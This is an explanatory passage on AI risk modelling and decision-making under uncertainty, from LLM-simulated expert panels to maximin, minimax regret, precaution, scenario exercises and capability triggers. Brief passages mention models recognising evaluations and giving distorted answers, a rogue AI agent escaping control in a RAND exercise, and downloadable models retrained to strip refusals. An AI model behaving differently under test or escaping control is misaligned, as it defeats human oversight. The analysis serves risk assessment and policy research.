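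They also asked which inputs caused the change in risk. Because the model multiplies its inputs, they compared the logarithms of the increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, losses would rise eightfold, with the attackers accounting for a third of the rise (log 2 ÷ log 8) and the chance of success for two thirds. No single input was the main cause in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, partly because the imaginary specialists thought that criminals who attacked more often would run a greater risk of arrest.

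The biggest behavioural factor missing from the estimate is how defenders would respond. Murray and colleagues left it out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. For example, if AI would triple the number of successful attacks against unchanged defences, but defenders use AI to stop half of those attacks, the increase is 50% instead of 200%. The researchers also assume that attackers can get around all the safeguards on AI systems, which raises the estimate further.

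Other simplifications make the estimate too low. More people will probably attempt a crime when it is more likely to succeed, but the method doesn't directly link the number of attempts to the chance of success. Suppose there are either 100 or 200 attempts, each with either a 1% or a 2% chance of success, and both values of each input are equally likely. If the two inputs vary independently, the average number of successes is 2.25, and the worst case (200 attempts at 2%) has a 25% chance. If they always rise together, the average is 2.5 and the worst case has a 50% chance. The average barely changes, but the chance of the worst case doubles, which would matter a great deal to a government preparing for it.

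All nine scenarios also begin with a person who wants to do harm, so none would have included the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted. Murray and colleagues say they believe their methodology can also be applied to a loss of control, but acknowledge that such a scenario has no baseline without AI. There are also no attackers to count, so the modeller has to estimate how often an AI system will act against its instructions.

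### Language models in place of experts

Expert panels are slow and expensive. A panel with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and a 1990 American assessment of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts by having one model play five imaginary experts in a Delphi panel.

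Nobody knows the true answers to most questions in a risk model, so Lorenz and Fritz first used questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's results on a hacking test and asked the imaginary experts to estimate them from other systems' results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results on three tests. Their average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers concealed the names of the systems and tests, so the models were using prior information about those systems and tests.

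This is easier than estimating the risk from a system more capable than any yet built. On one test, the largest error occurred when the hidden system had outperformed every system shown to the models. The models were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared the models with two human panels that had estimated how much AI would help attackers develop malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points away from the other panel (16.6 − 5.0). A model's estimates can be close to those of a human panel, but we don't know which panel was more accurate.

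Agreement was worse for the number of attackers and the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues had found the same in their own comparison. Their simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Language models are therefore least dependable as substitutes for experts when estimating what people will do, which is also where the human experts disagree most.

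Adding more simulated experts doesn't help much if one model simulates them all, because their answers are closer to one expert's repeated answers than to those of separate experts. In the study by Lorenz and Fritz, different characters simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by only 0.5 after discussion. The same character simulated by different models still differed by 4.4 points.

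One clear advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can question them again at almost no cost. In one case, both models gave strangely low figures for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most of the imaginary experts had misread the question. They had multiplied the share of victims who paid, 30%, by the $550,000 that those victims paid, to get $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human experts' estimate. A mistake like this could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary survey.

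### A lower bound that nobody can check

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to discuss the obstacles to reliable risk models. One obstacle is that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too. But modelling the relationship between every pair of inputs would take a lot of information, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45.

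A model with dozens of steps can therefore give a false impression of accuracy if the data are poor. Some participants preferred simpler models, and there was growing agreement that the field will need several different models. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That would be enough to decide where to spend money, much as the Reactor Safety Study could direct attention to small leaks even though its probabilities were doubtful.

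Participants in the discussion also suggested that many current models give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only a few of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe. American aviation rules require that failures preventing a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and no AI risk model can yet support a comparable claim. The results may not even be a lower bound, because a model that leaves out defenders and safeguards can overstate the risk from the scenarios it includes, and nobody knows whether that outweighs the risk from the scenarios it omits.

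Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI to estimate the risk from AI is circular, because the systems doing the estimating are built in the same way as those being assessed. As they become more capable, they may also recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation and give distorted answers.

The usual way to test a model is to compare its predictions with events. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but a model of AI catastrophe is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Parts of such a model can still be tested. Murray and colleagues report that one of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransom attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see. They will have good reason to revise the model if the rise doesn't appear. Even if it does, they will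 have to show that AI caused it, because criminals' methods and AI systems are changing at the same time.

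## Choosing what to do when the probabilities cannot be trusted

A government that waits for events to test its risk models may get the results too late to act on them. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control". People can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects on society. Once the effects are clear, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that it is hard to control. Leaded petrol followed this pattern. A ban in 1925 would have inconvenienced a young industry, but by the time scientists had measured the damage, drivers worldwide depended on the fuel.

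The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do nothing or cause harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The evidence can also go out of date. By the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial of novices, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

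*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong measures may weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing a border can stop an epidemic early on, when officials know little about the disease, but does much less once the disease has spread. The comparison supports early action on AI only if AI harms would spread in a similar way. Epidemiologists know how infections multiply from records of many past epidemics, but nobody has comparable records for AI.

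Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct when they turn out to be mistakes. He did not think better prediction would solve the dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging deeply with his work. His advice applies directly to downloadable AI models, since nobody can recall the copies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among the requirements for control. A government could have the last three and still have no technical means of recalling a downloaded model.

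### One decision under several rules

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies go ahead with a new kind of AI or restrict it. The invented numbers below show how good or bad each result would be.

| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −100 |
| Restrict | 4 | −10 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the higher expected value, the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, going ahead is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Restricting is worth 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p. The two are equal when 96p = 6, so the break-even probability is 6.25%. Restricting has the higher expected value whenever p is above that.

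The exact probability matters only if the plausible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point of 6.25%. If one adviser puts the danger at 8% and another at 40%, both should recommend restriction, so the government doesn't have to decide who is right. But the median LEAP expert's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, which fall on both sides of that point.

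The break-even point also depends on how well restriction works. The −10 is based on restriction preventing most of the harm. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, and failure led to the full −100, the average outcome of restricting in the dangerous case would be −55, and the break-even probability would rise to 11.8%. Anyone who thinks restrictions would just push development to another country should require a higher probability of danger before supporting them.

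Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the government picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it would restrict, because −10 is better than −100. Under minimax regret, it considers how far each option could fall short of the best choice in the same circumstances, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) puts the question as "how much better could we have done?" If AI is harmless, restricting gives 4 instead of 10, a regret of 6. If AI is dangerous, going ahead gives −100 instead of −10, a regret of 90. The government would again restrict, because its largest possible regret would be 6 rather than 90.

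If the −100 were −14 instead, the largest regret from going ahead would be 4, so minimax regret would favour going ahead, while maximin would still favour restricting. The table shows which option each of the three rules favours as the possible loss grows.

| Payoff if the government goes ahead and AI is dangerous | Expected value favours restricting if the danger is above | Minimax regret favours | Maximin favours |
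|---|---|---|---|
| −14 | 60% | Going ahead | Restricting |
| −100 | 6.25% | Restricting | Restricting |
| −1,000 | 0.6% | Restricting | Restricting |

Each rule depends on assumptions that people can reasonably reject. Expected value requires a probability, and treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10. Maximin ignores the benefits lost through caution, so it would favour restriction in the −14 case even if going ahead with harmless AI brought a gain of a million. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which compares such rules for climate policy, describes maximin as often too conservative.

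Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. The −14 version could also include a total ban, which scores −20 if AI is harmless and −3 if it is dangerous. The ban's largest regret is 30, so the rule rejects it. But −3 is now the best result in the dangerous case, which raises the largest regret to 11 for going ahead and 7 for restricting. The rule therefore switches from going ahead to restricting. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme policy to make a moderate one look better.

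### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle resembles maximin, but governments have written it into treaties and laws. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to object to, but it gives little guidance because it doesn't establish which measures are cost-effective.

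The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions whenever an activity might cause harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists and activists endorsed a version of this in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. Under this rule, a company could not release an AI model until it had shown that the model was safe.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would rule out nuclear power because there might be an accident, but it would also rule out a ban, because the country might burn more coal instead, which causes deaths from air pollution. Restricting AI could likewise delay a medicine or leave a country with weaker defences against cyberattacks. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because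 people notice some risks and overlook others.

One reply is to reserve strong precaution for irreversible catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepts a principle of this kind. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a 2006 version on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. His principle applies when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and risk unacceptable outcomes if they choose anything else. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which stops people from invoking the principle against any disaster they can imagine.

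AI meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful. A patient whose illness AI might help cure cares a great deal about the gains from going ahead. The cautious option must also be acceptable, and Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which could also do irreversible harm. Gardiner's version therefore supports a short delay for testing more strongly than a permanent ban, because a delay gives up less and is easier to reverse.

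### Rehearsing several futures

None of these rules helps a government that has failed to think of the right possibilities. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. One is to keep regulation flexible, and the other is to study early the different futures a technology might bring.

Scenario planning is the oldest method of studying several futures. Planners pick the few uncertainties that matter most to their decision, combine them into contrasting stories, and consider how their plans would work out in each. Shell made the method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners asked managers to imagine oil-producing countries sharply restricting supply, shortly before those countries did so. The mainframe maker in Harford's story, which did not foresee laptops, needed this kind of exercise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses four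 scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from stagnation to accelerating progress.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. It argues that many proposals for governing very advanced AI fail this test, because writing the story exposes problems that an abstract argument hides. For example, someone who proposes that governments pause AI development in an emergency has to describe who notices the emergency, who has the authority to order the pause, and what rival countries do next. But a skilled writer can make a bad policy succeed in a story, and the added detail can make that success seem more likely, as it did for the analysts in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, who judged a detailed story more likely than a simpler one.

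RAND has run such exercises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Girven, who works on them, reports that in about a year his team held 52 two-hour sessions using nine crisis scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. In one scenario, a huge cyberattack may or may not be the work of an AI agent that nobody controls. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so they considered it essential to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that the country's current capabilities could not cope with the attack, and that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible because it would have spread so widely.

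The second finding depends heavily on how difficult the organisers made the scenario. The first is more useful, because the same problem would arise in a much milder attack. A government could start a war by retaliating against China for an attack by an escaped AI system. Improving its ability to trace attacks would help whether or not rogue AI is a real threat.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

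The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. This makes it easier for people to admit doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. The team can also focus on causes, since nobody has to argue about whether the project will fail.

Casper co-wrote the 2026 paper on AI-enabled terrorism from Harvard's Belfer Center, which uses this method. He told the Harvard Gazette that the imagined event is a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage.

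The two likely sources Casper identifies, downloadable models and poorly protected commercial ones, need different safeguards. A company that controls access to its model can remove dangerous research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor conversations and block users who keep asking about biological hazards. Casper considers this combination strong, though imperfect. Downloadable models are much harder to protect. He says that retraining one to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that users have altered to stop refusing requests.

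A pre-mortem assumes that the disaster happens, so it can't show that it will. Casper's forecast that credible risks will emerge within months or a year or two, if they haven't already, is based on how quickly dangerous capabilities have spread. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* is more sceptical, finding limited evidence that AI makes terrorists much more capable. It argues that they have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That is a good reason to doubt that they will attempt elaborate laboratory work, but it is less reassuring about downloadable models, which are already cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and may become reliable.

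### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Robust decision making uses a computer to examine many more possible futures than a handful of stories can cover. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

Analysts first agree with the people affected on the goals, the available policies and what is uncertain. They then simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors. Next, they look for conditions shared by the futures in which a policy fails, revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run the simulation again. When RAND researchers tested a water agency's plan in Southern California this way, they found that it became too expensive mainly when the region grew drier, imported water became scarcer and less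 rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those conditions.

The AI decision illustrates this on a small scale if we add a third policy, staged release, in which companies first offer the AI to a limited group and the government restricts it if problems appear. The dangerous case then splits into two, because the problems may or may not appear in time.

| | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous, with a timely warning | AI is dangerous, without one |
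|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Restrict | 4 | −10 | −10 |
| Staged release | 8 | −15 | −80 |

Staged release comes within 5 points of the best option in the first two futures but falls 70 points short in the third, so the government should find out how likely it is to get a warning. If AI has a 10% chance of being dangerous, staged release has a higher expected value than restriction only if a warning would come in time in more than 52% of dangerous cases. If the chance is 30%, the threshold is 93%. If it is 5%, staged release is better even without any warnings. Better monitoring makes staged release safer at all three probabilities, and the government can improve monitoring while experts still disagree about the probability of danger.

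*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating thousands of scenarios for AI and designing policies that can adapt as events unfold. But a simulation needs a model of causes. Hydrologists can estimate how much less water a drier climate would provide, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much less likely an AI takeover would be if every company hired an auditor. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and involving the public. Comparing several models would show where a recommendation depends on one disputed theory, but all of them could omit the same cause.

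### Commitments triggered by measured capabilities

Developers can also agree in advance on what evidence would make them act. In an if-then commitment, a company promises a specific response if its AI reaches a specified level of ability. For instance, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with making a biological weapon, the company will add security, restrict access and monitor use. People who disagree about whether AI will reach that level can still accept the commitment, because the company has to do little if it never does.

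The first requirement is a test that detects the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research on evaluations that work even when models recognize them, and on red lines clear enough to apply in practice. Until such tests exist, a company has to decide what to do when the result is unclear. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. This was a modest use of the precautionary principle, since they acted without proof of danger.

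The trigger must also leave time to respond. Suppose that a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six. The ability could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the company would have to set the trigger at about 35% of the level it considers dangerous. If the safeguards took another six months to build, the trigger would have to be at 12.5% of that level.

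The acceptable level of ability should be lower still for downloadable models, because more people can modify them and the developer doesn't control where they are run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should judge these models by what a well-resourced group could make them do after further training, rather than by how they behave on release.

Finally, the response has to be specific, and someone has to make sure it happens. Companies' frameworks from 2025 used similar words for different promises. Meta promised to stop development if the risk was "critical", while Microsoft promised further review and safeguards. Most frameworks set no explicit limit on the probability of harm, and outsiders have done little to check compliance. A company can also rewrite its promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

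Governments can use triggers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that they should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger is easier to verify because an outside group could set the projects. Verifying the second depends on records that the companies hold and on what counts as "substantially".

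### Measures that help in many futures

Triggers are no use if the danger arrives without a measurable warning. This is the main argument for resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Casper describes managing AI risk as making disasters less frequent and more endurable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ways to build resilience, such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that governments that want to win the AI race should make resilience a core part of their national strategy.

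Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI turned out to be harmless. Suppose that a system for detecting new diseases costs $1 billion a year and reduces the damage from any pandemic by 20%. If natural pandemics have a 2% chance of occurring each year and cause $500 billion in damage, the system saves an average of $2 billion a year. That is more than it costs, even without counting any risk from AI, so both sceptics and pessimists about AI can support it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) also includes early warning of disease outbreaks among the capabilities proposed in RAND's exercises on AI and biological weapons.

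Some sceptics do reach this conclusion. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects most talk of an AI apocalypse but accepts that governments, criminals and others could use AI to do terrible damage. Its authors have spent years criticising predictions of environmental collapse, and say that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They expect the necessary measures to be more readily available and less sweeping than either side in the debate believes.

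This works much better for some disasters than for others. Backup power and disease surveillance could save many lives after an attack, but they would do little against an AI system that had permanently taken control, and nothing after extinction. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) therefore recommends that governments favour measures that are valuable in many possible futures, but also those that give cheap protection against the most severe ones. Governments should review their choices regularly, and whenever events reach signposts agreed in advance. According to the paper, any broad set of AI scenarios is likely to produce far more needs than a government can afford to meet, so it will have to choose among them.

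### The likelihoods that remain

Anyone choosing among those needs has to judge which futures deserve attention, and critics can fairly object that this brings probabilities back in. Nobody tests an AI policy against an invasion from space, because it seems too unlikely. Gardiner's requirement that a feared outcome be "realistic" is a rough probability threshold. A company that sets a trigger also has to judge how likely harm is at each level of ability.

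Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but when there are two options and two possible outcomes, it always picks the same option as expected value with a 50% chance of each outcome. A government that uses it to avoid guessing the danger therefore makes the same choice as one that guessed 50%. In the original table, 50% is above the break-even point of 6.25%, so both rules favour restricting. In the −14 version, it is below the break-even point of 60%, so both favour going ahead.

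The climate study mentioned above combines the two approaches, using expected values for uncertain quantities within each model and minimax regret for disagreements about which model is right. Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real decisions about trade-offs. If protecting against a cyberattack costs the same as protecting against a pandemic, and a government can afford only one, it has to form some view of which threat is more likely or more damaging.

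Likelihoods can't be avoided, as the objection says, but these methods reduce how much anyone has to know about them. Deciding whether a danger's probability is above or below 6.25% is easier than choosing between 10% and 20%, and deciding whether a future is plausible enough to plan for is easier still. Analysts can also leave the probabilities until last. In the staged release example, they would first find that the policy fails when no warning comes, and only then ask experts whether the chance of a timely warning is above or below 52%. Experts may not know that either, but they can study it, unlike the probability of extinction, by looking at how often companies have noticed smaller failures in time.
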